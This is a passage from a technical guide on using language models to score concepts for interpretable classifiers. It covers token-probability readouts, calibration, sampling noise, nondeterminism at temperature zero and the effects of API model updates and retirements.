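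A stronger argument for token probabilities is that they don't depend on a random draw. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten written ratings per answer at a temperature of 0.7, even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. For some models the figure was 40% to 50%.

Using token probabilities instead of written answers makes a far bigger difference for yes/no questions, where the written answer has only two values. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve math problems and then judge whether their own solutions were correct. They measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. For Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school problems, the rate was 58% with the written verdict and 87% with the probability of "yes". Across all three models and both problem sets, using the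 probability raised the rate by 15 to 29 percentage points. A bottleneck that records only "yes" or "no" for each concept may therefore discard a lot of useful information.

Averaging over more answers makes a score more precise but doesn't correct the bias a prompt introduces. In an example from Siledar and colleagues, human raters scored a summary 2.33 out of 5 for how well it covered the main points of the reviews. Mistral 7B's many answers to the G-Eval prompt averaged 4.09, while the researchers' own prompt produced a score of 2.72.

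### When a token isn't the answer

Language models assign probabilities to tokens, which are pieces of text, so the scoring program has to work out which tokens correspond to which answer. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues found that several of Llama's tokens can spell "yes". A matching rule can also include too many tokens. Gulati and Wunder report that searching for tokens beginning with "no" finds 765 in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "November". In their tests, this search gave almost the same results as exact matching, presumably because the model gives "November" hardly any probability as a verdict. An exact list is still safer, and it takes minutes to make.

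Numbers with two digits are more dangerous. Some vocabularies have one token for "10", and others build it from "1" and "0". In the second case, the probability of a 10 is

p(10) = p("1") × p("0" after "1")

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to "8", 0.4 to "9" and 0.3 to "1" as the first token of its rating, and always follows "1" with "0". The expected rating is 9.0, but a program that reads only the first token and treats "1" as a rating of 1 would calculate 6.3. As the probability of a 10 rises, the calculated score falls toward 1.

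This could explain the poor results of the Qwen models in the table. The test used a scale from 0 to 10, and Qwen's tokenizer splits "10" into two digits, while Llama 3's has a single token for it. Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated probabilities instead, but the same Qwen models did well with the yes probability, so their token probabilities weren't poor in general. Qwen3 32B's expected values even had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings on one benchmark, as one would expect if many of the best answers got some of the lowest scores. Repeating the test on a scale from 0 to 9 would show which explanation is right. For a bottleneck, a scale with single-digit ratings, such as 1 to 5, is simplest.

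Some of the probability may also fall on tokens that aren't on the scale at all. The formula that Girrbach and colleagues give for the expected value doesn't correct for this. If a fifth of the probability in the first example went to words such as "The", and the rest kept its proportions, the sum would fall from 3.35 to 2.68. Dividing by the probability on the scale restores it:

E = Σ_s p(s) × s / Σ_s p(s)

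The denominator is worth recording for every text, because a low value means that the score rests on a small part of what the model was likely to write. The denominator may even be zero. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Prometheus, a small model trained for grading, did not follow the new prompts, and its expected values got every pair wrong. Random guessing would have got half right, so the program probably found no usable ratings and gave every answer the same score.

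The first token may not match the full answer, even when the permitted tokens have a large share of the probability. In the earlier example of a format that permitted only "Yes" and "No", "Yes" had a probability of 0.3 and "No" had 0.2, so the normalized yes probability was 0.6, although the model's unrestricted answer meant "no". A model can also begin with "Yes" and then contradict it. To find out how often this happens, one can let the model write full answers for a few dozen reviews and compare them with the token scores.

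### What a service returns

With an open model, the program can read the probability of every token, but commercial services return fewer or none. Gulati and Wunder put the typical limit at the 20 most probable tokens and tested its effect by recalculating their "yes" probabilities from only those tokens. The share of correct solutions that outscored incorrect ones changed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For at most 7 of 4,883 solutions, neither "yes" nor "no" was in the top 20, and the program recorded 0.5.

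The limit should be equally harmless for a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, at least 81 of the 101 ratings would be missing, so the expected value would leave out part of the distribution whenever the model spread its probability widely.

Access to token probabilities also depends on the model. Chuang and colleagues got theirs for GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI's API, but a later OpenAI model may not provide them. Anyone who builds a bottleneck on token probabilities should check the documentation for the exact model and settings, because switching to a model without them would mean changing the readout.

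If each query covers one concept and one review, scoring 800 reviews on ten concepts takes 8,000 queries with token probabilities, while sampling each rating 100 times takes 800,000. Ten samples would often be enough for a concept with a small weight, since a standard error of 0.08 moves the logit by only 0.08 at a weight of 1.

### Reasoning before the rating

If the model explains itself first, the probabilities behind its rating depend on the explanation it happened to write. Writing t for the explanation, the expected value over all possible explanations is

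E[s] = Σ_t p(t) × E[s | t]

A single run gives only one of the terms E[s | t], the expected score given one explanation t. Suppose that half of the possible explanations treat a long wait mentioned in a review as a passing remark and lead to a near-certain 2, while the other half treat it as a serious complaint and lead to a near-certain 4. The expected value over all explanations is 3, but a token-probability score from any one run will be close to 2 or 4. Nearly all the probability in that run will also fall on one rating, because the explanation has already determined it. The score comes near 3 only when it is averaged over several runs.

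This may be why reasoning often fails to improve token-based scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that prompts without reasoning beat prompts with reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the expected value was used. When Chuang and colleagues asked for an explanation of up to 40 words before the rating, the largest gap between climate leaders and other companies fell from 0.44 to 0.39. The explanation helped slightly when the model compared two companies directly, so the harm seems specific to numerical ratings.

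The earlier advice to leave room for free text still holds for concepts that take some working out. A question such as "Does the review complain about the wait?" rarely needs it, so the model can answer directly and the token probabilities can supply the score. When a concept does need reasoning, averaging the scores from several complete runs works better than using token probabilities. This is the case for Ludan and colleagues' prompt, where the reasoning comes first and the probabilities of the answer tokens would probably add little to the answer itself.

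### Overconfidence

A yes probability is calibrated if it matches how often the concept is really present:

P(concept present | score = p) = p

If the scores are calibrated, four in five reviews with a score of 0.8 should contain a complaint. A model that has only learned to predict text can be fairly well calibrated on questions with a few fixed answers. Preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people like, can make this calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards.

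In the math experiment, between 68% and 96% of the scores, depending on the model and the problem set, were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. A good judge should be that sure about easy cases, but Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of the harder problems wrong, and 68% of its scores on those problems were that extreme. If these extreme scores had been right 98% of the time, correct solutions would have outscored incorrect ones in more than 90% of comparisons, even if the remaining scores were no better than chance. The actual figure was 70%, so many of the extreme scores must have been wrong. Gulati and Wunder didn't test the models before preference training, so their results can't show where the overconfidence came from.

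Girrbach and colleagues argue that token-based scores solve the calibration problem because one can scale and shift them freely without changing their order. This is too optimistic. A linear label predictor already absorbs any scaling and shifting through its weights and intercept, but this can't fix every kind of overconfidence. Suppose that the concept is present in 50% of the texts with a yes probability of 0.5, in 75% of those with 0.9 and in 87.5% of those with 0.98. Scaling and shifting can get the first and last values right, but then 0.9 becomes 0.81 instead of 0.75. Getting all three right takes a curved correction, such as

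ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original score and p′ the corrected one. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 become 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Estimating a and b requires texts that people have labeled for the concept, probably at least a hundred per concept, and has to be repeated for each new prompt or model.

Written ratings can be badly calibrated too. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Qwen2.5 and Selene-1 gave average ratings between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected. When most texts get a 7, 8 or 9, a label predictor can't recover the differences that the ratings leave out.

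### Confidence or degree

The model can also write a probability as its answer, as it occasionally did for Feng and colleagues. In one example, from a bottleneck for identifying birds called buntings, the model answered every concept question about a photo of a real bunting with 0 or 1. For a photo of a dog wearing rainbow-colored wings, it gave 0.5 for vibrant feathers, explaining that the colors were vibrant but the wings had no actual feathers.

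Feng and colleagues present this as a case where the model was unsure and a person can tell from its explanation when to step in. The explanation is useful, but it doesn't describe any uncertainty about the photo, since the model had recognized both the colors and the lack of feathers. The 0.5 seems to mean that half of the concept applied. A strict reading of the question would give 0, because there are no feathers. One example also can't show whether written probabilities are calibrated, which would take many images or texts with known answers.

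A yes probability of 0.6 for slow service is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the review contains either a complaint or no complaint, and that the model leans toward a complaint. It could also mean that the review contains a moderate complaint. Three invented reviews show how the readouts treat confidence and degree differently:

| Review | Yes probability | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Expected value, from 0 to 1 |
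|---|---|---|---|
| "Our starters were a little slow to arrive" | 0.97 | Nearly all on 2 | 0.25 |
| "We waited two hours and left hungry" | 0.99 | Nearly all on 5 | 1.00 |
| "You won't believe how fast they serve you here" | 0.60 | 0.4 on 1 and 0.6 on 5 | 0.60 |

The yes probability is almost the same for the mild complaint and the furious one because both are clearly complaints, but their expected values differ. The third review may be sarcastic, and both methods give it 0.6. The yes probability correctly reflects this uncertainty, but a moderate complaint could have the same expected value, and the program can't tell the two cases apart from that value unless it also stores the spread.

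This difference helps explain why yes probabilities correlated less well with graded ratings for most of the models in the table. Girrbach and colleagues point to the bunching of the scores near 0 and 1. Some bunching would occur even with a perfect model, since the question asks whether an answer is good, not how good it is. If quality is spread evenly and the model answers "yes" for everything in the upper half and "no" for the rest, the correlation between its answers and the true quality is √3/2, or about 0.87. Multiplying the written ratings' correlations by 0.87 gives 0.51 for Phi-4, 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.46 for Qwen3 14B, close to the yes probabilities' actual correlations of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.46. Qwen2.5 72B is an exception, at 0.61 instead of the expected 0.54. The calculation is rough because real ratings aren't spread evenly, but it suggests that the lower correlations come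 mostly from the form of the question rather than from overconfidence.

The distinction also changes the prediction. Take the restaurant review with a food score of 0.9 and a yes probability of 0.6 for slow service. If 0.6 is a degree, the contribution is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8, the logit is 0.5 and the probability of a positive label is 0.62. If 0.6 is confidence, there are two possible cases:

- With a complaint (probability 0.6), the logit is −0.7 and the probability of a positive label is 0.33.
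- Without one (probability 0.4), the logit is 2.3 and the probability is 0.91.

Their weighted average is (0.6 × 0.33) + (0.4 × 0.91) = 0.56. The label predictor would still output 0.62, and the explanation would list a contribution of −1.8, which is wrong in both cases.

Whoever writes the concept therefore has to decide what the score should measure. "Complains about slow service" works as a yes/no concept if any complaint counts, and the yes probability then measures confidence. If the strength of the complaint matters, the prompt should specify a scale for it with defined levels. This ambiguity is another reason Feng and colleagues prefer zeros and ones. A graded score for "gray breast" might be 0.2 when the bird has a blue breast or a gray head, whereas a person would enter 0. A user who wants to correct such a score can't tell whether 0.2 is a mistake.

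## Random sampling and variation at temperature zero

A scoring model can give the same review two different scores even when the prompt, scale and readout stay the same. Some of this variation is deliberate, because sampling picks each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still change with the number of other requests the server is handling.

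### The noise in a sampled rating

In the main example from the previous section, the ratings from 1 to 5 had probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, and the expected rating E was 3.35. A single sampled rating r has a variance of

Var(r) = Σ_s p(s) × (s − E)² = 0.93

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is 0.96 points, or 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weight of −3, the logit's standard deviation is 0.72. If the food score stays at 0.9, one run in ten will produce a 5 for slow service and a negative label. In 45% of runs, the rating will be 4 or 5 and slow service will contribute the most to the logit.

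Sampled yes/no answers are noisier. If "yes" has probability p, a single answer (coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no") has variance p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 the standard deviation is 0.49, which gives the logit a standard deviation of 1.47.

Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples. Reducing the noise in the logit to 0.1 takes 53 samples for the five-point rating and 216 for the yes/no answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces the variance of the rating from 0.93 to 0.64, but it also shifts the mean slightly.

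Sampling noise depends heavily on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and measured the share of questions that got the same answer at least nine times. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share was 79% at a temperature of 0.3 and 50% at 1.0. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 98% and 94%. This test is fairly lenient, since an answer with a probability of 0.9 would pass 74% of the time.

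The small Llama's overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points. As with the prompt templates in the second section, many individual answers changed even though the average stayed steady.

Disagreement between samples can be useful, though. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right on 86% of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 62% of all questions. A bottleneck could similarly use the spread of sampled scores to pick out texts for a person to check.

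### What a seed does and doesn't fix

Software makes its random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express a sampled output Y as

Y = D(P, R)

where P stands for the token probabilities, R for the state of the generator and D for the decoding procedure. A seed fixes R. The output repeats only if P is also the same, which requires the same model, the same context and the same arithmetic.

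The same seed can still produce different ratings. Suppose the random number generator produces a number u between 0 and 1, and the program divides that range among the five ratings in proportion to their probabilities. If a rating of 3 covers 0.15 to 0.55, then u = 0.549 gives a 3. If rounding on the server lowers the probability of a 3 by 0.002, its interval ends at 0.548 and the same u gives a 4. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that a seed usually can't remove this kind of variation in a service that someone else runs.

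Processing requests together can also disturb the draw itself, for example if the random number depends on a request's slot in the batch. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has a sampling function that avoids this. As Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, explain, the function calculates noise g from the seed, adds it to each token's raw score z and takes the token with the highest total:

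token = argmax_i (z_i + g_i)

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is as likely to be selected as in ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. The same input and seed always produce the same token, provided the raw scores are the same.

A fixed seed makes the score repeatable but no more accurate. In the example, a rating of 2 has a one-in-ten chance, but a seed that produces it once will produce it every time. Averaging ten samples therefore requires ten different seeds, because ten runs with one seed repeat the same draw.

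### Why the answer changes at temperature zero

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy in the best run was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than in the worst. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 92.7% of public relations questions but only 50.0% of college math questions. It didn't produce identical text in all ten runs for any math question.

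Those models are now old, but newer ones also vary at temperature zero, as shown by the repeated runs in Kim and colleagues' test of reversed scales.

When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual methods for speeding up a server, its output was the same every time. This suggested that the variation at temperature zero came from how services process requests.

The underlying problem is that computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits,

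(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

Each 0.004 disappears in rounding in the first line, but in the second, the sum of the two small numbers is large enough to change the last digit. Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in random orders produces 102 different results.

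A common explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The order of the additions changes with the size of the batch instead:

1. The server groups requests from different users into a batch, because a GPU works more efficiently on many requests at once.
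2. When the batch is large, the kernel (the program that carries out one operation on the GPU) can assign complete sums to each core.
3. When the batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial results.
4. The new order of additions changes the last digits of the raw scores, which can change the most probable token if two tokens are nearly tied.

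The number of requests in a batch depends on traffic, so a review scored on a busy afternoon can get a different score at night, even though the computation contains no random step. A system is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

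This demonstrates the cause convincingly, but the 80 different texts are a poor guide to how much a concept score varies. If the model had been answering a yes/no question with its first token, every run would have given the same answer.

### Long answers and short ones

Each generated token is another chance for a near-tie to go the other way. If every token had the same independent probability q of changing, the probability of at least one change in L tokens would be

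P(change) = 1 − (1 − q)^L

With an invented q of 0.0005, the formula gives 0.05% for a one-token rating and 9.5% for a rating that follows 199 tokens of reasoning. Real tokens vary greatly in how close they are to a tie, so the formula only illustrates the effect of length.

Once two outputs differ by one token, the text after it tends to differ too. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token answers with Llama 3.1 8B, first one request at a time and then in batches that varied with traffic. In most cases, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but very few tokens matched in sequence after it.

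A different explanation can still lead to the same score. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *BlockLock*. Two runs of the same prompt, batched with different requests, produced identical texts in only 52.59% of comparisons. But when they tested 188 requests for a function call, a short structured output similar to the JSON in a scoring prompt, only two calls changed, or about 1%. The rate for a bottleneck with short answers is probably closer to this. Atil and colleagues also found that shorter outputs went with more stable answers.

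Scores are therefore more likely to vary between runs when a prompt asks for reasoning first, as the one Ludan and colleagues used does, than when it asks for the rating directly.

### Precision, hardware and experts

Most servers store numbers in 16 bits to save memory and time. In the common BF16 format, neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Qi and colleagues traced one change in Qwen3-8B's output to the 280th token, where a raw score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and reversed the ranking of two tokens. This was the smallest change the format allows at that size. Using 32 bits reduces the variation but doubles the memory needed for the model's parameters.

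That change happened with only one request in the batch. Qi and colleagues repeated the same request on an H100 GPU, and a widely used software component for the attention calculation gave different results. When they turned it off, the results were identical. Batch size explains most of the variation on a shared server, but running requests one at a time doesn't guarantee repeatable results, so the setup still needs to be tested.

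Changing the hardware can also change the result, because a different type of GPU, or two GPUs instead of one, can add the same numbers in a different order. The new result can still be perfectly repeatable on the new hardware. Under greedy decoding, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9% depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. Reasoning models are particularly exposed to such differences because they write long outputs.

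Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert processes from each batch and drop the rest. Tokens from other users' requests could then affect how the model processes a review, in addition to any effect from rounding. Qi and colleagues mention this risk but tested no such models, and Hydari and Iqbal list it without measuring it. The problem doesn't affect every implementation, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model and batch-invariant kernels alone made its answers about Feynman identical.

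### Borderline concepts vary most

At temperature zero, small variations in token probabilities change the written answer only when they change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities directly. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, and repeated each prompt 50 times with batches of 2 to 16 requests. They compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the context was always the same.

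Variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax function. For two possible answers, a small change Δz in the gap between their raw scores changes the probability by roughly

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × Δz

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The table shows how much the probability of "yes" changes when its raw score rises by 0.125, the rounding step from the Qwen3-8B example.

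| Probability of "yes" before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 0.911 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.001 |

The sensitive range has no sharp boundary, which may be why Fu and colleagues' abstract gives it as 0.1 to 0.9 instead. The variation was similar in size across all four models, all four processors, and versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but it increased with batch size. All the tests used BF16 and a single GPU.

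About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, but this figure covers the ten most probable tokens at each step, and most of those have a probability close to zero. For a review that hints at slow service without stating it, the probability of "yes" may well be between 0.2 and 0.8, so the review's score would vary far more than most of these probabilities did.

Fu and colleagues suggest that one run could be enough to estimate a model's sensitivity, because its token probabilities show where variation is possible. This would take little extra computation for a bottleneck that already records them. However, a stable score can still be wrong. For example, rounding would hardly change the overconfident yes probabilities in Gulati and Wunder's math experiment.

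Fu and colleagues also expect this variation to matter at temperatures above zero, but its effect on a single sampled concept score is small compared with that of the sampling itself. If the random number is held fixed, shifting the probability of "yes" by 0.03 changes the answer about 3% of the time, whereas two independent draws at a probability of 0.5 disagree half the time.

### Working through a near-tie

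Rounding can have a much larger effect when the readout uses only the most probable rating. In the example at the start of this section, ratings of 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35. The gap between their raw scores is ln(0.40 / 0.35) = 0.13, about the size of one BF16 step for raw scores between 16 and 32.

Suppose a busier server shifts the probabilities of 3 and 4 to 0.37 and 0.38, as the prompt change did in the previous section. Greedy decoding then gives a 4 instead of a 3. The table shows the effect on the restaurant prediction, with the food score still at 0.9.

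| | Written rating, before | Written rating, after | Expected value, before | Expected value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-service score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.588 | 0.595 |
| Slow-service contribution | −1.50 | −2.25 | −1.76 | −1.79 |
| Logit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Probability of a positive label | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With the written rating, slow service overtakes food (1.8) as the largest contribution, and the prediction falls almost to the cut-off. The score rises by less than 0.01 with the expected value, and food remains the largest contribution by a small margin.

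The expected value helps most when the model gives its rating immediately. If the model reasons first, a near-tie between tokens early in the reasoning can make the expected value jump too.

### Making a server repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They do this mainly by dividing up the work the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, an ordinary server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B. With batch-invariant kernels, it took 55 seconds at first and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

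LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode, which builds on the same work. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in this mode. The mode also slows every request in a batch. When one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

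LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' alternative, lets the server generate text at full speed and then checks it:

1. The server generates a block of tokens in ordinary batches.
2. It processes the block again in a batch of fixed size, in which the order of additions is always the same.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token and continues from there.

LLM-42 checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. When one request in 11 needed the check, the server produced 911 tokens per second, 2% less than with no checking. Checking selectively helps less on a server that only scores concepts, because every request then needs the check. When every request was checked, LLM-42 was usually faster than SGLang's deterministic mode, but it was 6% slower on a set of chatbot conversations.

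LLM-42 produces the first token of each answer without this check because it already processes the prompt in a repeatable way. A rating given as that first token would therefore not need the check.

Qi and colleagues' BlockLock keeps the batch shape fixed. In one version, BlockLock-Rows, the server always processes the same number of requests and pads each prompt to a set length, so ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order every time. The protected texts were identical in all reported tests. A second version, BlockLock-Pack, places one protected request at the end of a shared block and generates an answer only for that request.

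The table converts the reported costs into the share of output that a server loses in a given time.

| Method | Measured loss of output | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 24% to 60% | Slows every request and needs specially written kernels |
| LLM-42 | 2% with one protected request in 11, up to about 40% when all are protected | Tested on one 8-billion-parameter model |
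| BlockLock-Rows | About 5% to 6% on a standard server, 30% in one test with another program | Works only for a fixed batch size and setup |

The figures come from different hardware and workloads, and the highest loss for batch-invariant kernels comes from Qi and colleagues' comparison with their own method. BlockLock-Rows seems to have the lowest overhead for scoring many short texts of similar length, because they need little padding. Batch-invariant kernels give a stronger guarantee, because their results stay the same when the batch size changes.

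Someone who runs an open model may not need any of these methods. Scoring the texts one at a time on the same machine, after checking that repeated runs agree, is slow but gives repeatable scores. Sending the same texts in the same batches is faster and should also work for the training set, but a new review will be scored later in a different batch, which could change its score.

Customers of a commercial service can't choose its kernels or see its batches. They can use token probabilities, if the service provides them, or average several sampled answers. Both methods reduce the effect of near-ties but don't make the scores exactly repeatable. Changing the model version can also change the scores, even on a server whose results are repeatable.

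### Repeatable scores can still depend on wording

On a repeatable server, the review in the near-tie example would score 3 every time, but the probabilities of 3 and 4 would still be close. A paraphrase that moved 0.03 of the probability from 3 to 4 would change the written score from 0.50 to 0.75, as the busier server did. When Camuffo and colleagues swapped "likely" for "probable", their result changed by about as much.

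Running the same prompt twice would not reveal this weakness. The two scores would be identical, which someone could mistake for evidence that the score reflects the review alone. Repeatability does make other tests easier to interpret, because if a score changes after a rewording, the new prompt must have caused the change. Bellibatlu and colleagues had ordinary noise to subtract, but here there is none.

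## Model updates and retirements behind an API

Many bottlenecks use a commercial scoring model through an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a provider's servers. The provider controls the model, so the scores can change even if the person running the bottleneck changes nothing. Four events can cause this:

- The provider points a model name to a new version. For example, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for a model called gpt-5.6-sol.
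- The provider changes how it serves the model but keeps the name. It might quantize the model (store its parameters with fewer digits to save money), add hidden instructions or filter the output for safety.
- The provider announces that it will retire a snapshot, and requests fail after the shutdown date.
- The provider stops accepting a setting, such as a temperature of zero, or stops returning token probabilities.

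Retirements and rejected settings are usually easy to notice because the program gets an error message. After a redirect or a change in how the model is served, the program still gets scores that look normal.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. It may give only about two weeks' notice for preview models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*.

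Some snapshots last much longer than others. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in its name. GPT-4-0613, the snapshot that Ludan and colleagues used, dates from June 2023, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both that snapshot and the alias "gpt-4".

OpenAI can give less notice than its policy suggests. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available. OpenAI's list of retirements includes no reason.

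Both companies promise to give notice before they retire a model, but their deprecation pages contain no promise that its answers will stay the same until then.

To help users notice such changes, OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration behind an answer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* recommends sending the same seed with every request and checking the fingerprint, because a new value may mean different outputs. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint match, OpenAI warns of a small chance that the answers differ. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, likewise promises only a best effort to return the same answer.

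A changed fingerprint doesn't prove that the model changed either. In the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reports getting two fingerprints for gpt-3.5-turbo in four trials, presumably because different servers handled the requests. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, so a new system shouldn't depend on them.

### Settings that disappear with the old model

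Moving to a newer model can make it impossible to obtain scores the old way. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests to GPT-6 models must leave out the temperature and token-probability settings whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning turned off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature other than the default.

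OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna, which could still produce Chuang and colleagues' probability-weighted ratings with reasoning turned off. For GPT-5, it recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which offers neither greedy decoding nor token probabilities, so the remaining option is to average several written ratings.

Requesting a setting that a model doesn't support doesn't always cause an error. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer found that GPT-5.1 accepted one form of the request for token probabilities but didn't return any. A scoring program should therefore check that each response contains them.

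### How often outputs change

The best-known evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task.

A common objection is that part of the change came from how the models answered, not from lost ability. Both June versions made more formatting mistakes in code, and correct code can fail an automatic test if its format is unexpected. The result for prime numbers could also reflect a new default answer, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

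This objection is relevant to whether GPT-4 got worse, but it doesn't help someone running a concept bottleneck. If a new version outputs "no" by default, or adds text that the program can't parse, the concept scores change even if the model interprets the reviews as well as before.

OpenAI presented the March and June models as different versions, so the comparison isn't evidence of secret changes. Answers also vary somewhat without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried the same version again, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

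*ChatLog* (2023) is closer to concept scoring because one of its tasks was to identify emotions in a text. ChatGPT's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, was 24.90% in June, 28.88% in July and 25.10% in September. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between runs. But if an update caused the rise, someone who compared only June with September would have missed it.

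*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a newer test, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two runs. The provider can point that name to updated versions, so an update is a plausible cause. Single concept questions are very different from long conversations, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

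In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so they probably missed many smaller changes.

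Monitoring detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years. This is encouraging for users of dated snapshots, although a true rate of 0.4 changes a year would still produce no changes in 6.9 years about 6% of the time. Microsoft's Azure service had two changes on four endpoints in a combined 1.6 years, at least one of them in GPT-4o. Whether a model changes can therefore depend on the company that serves it as well as the company that made it.

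Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so even a version number in the name didn't guarantee a fixed model.

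Providers also change outputs by accident. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault raised the scores of 16% of reviews by 0.25, the overall average would rise by 0.04, which would be easy to overlook. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered hidden instructions.

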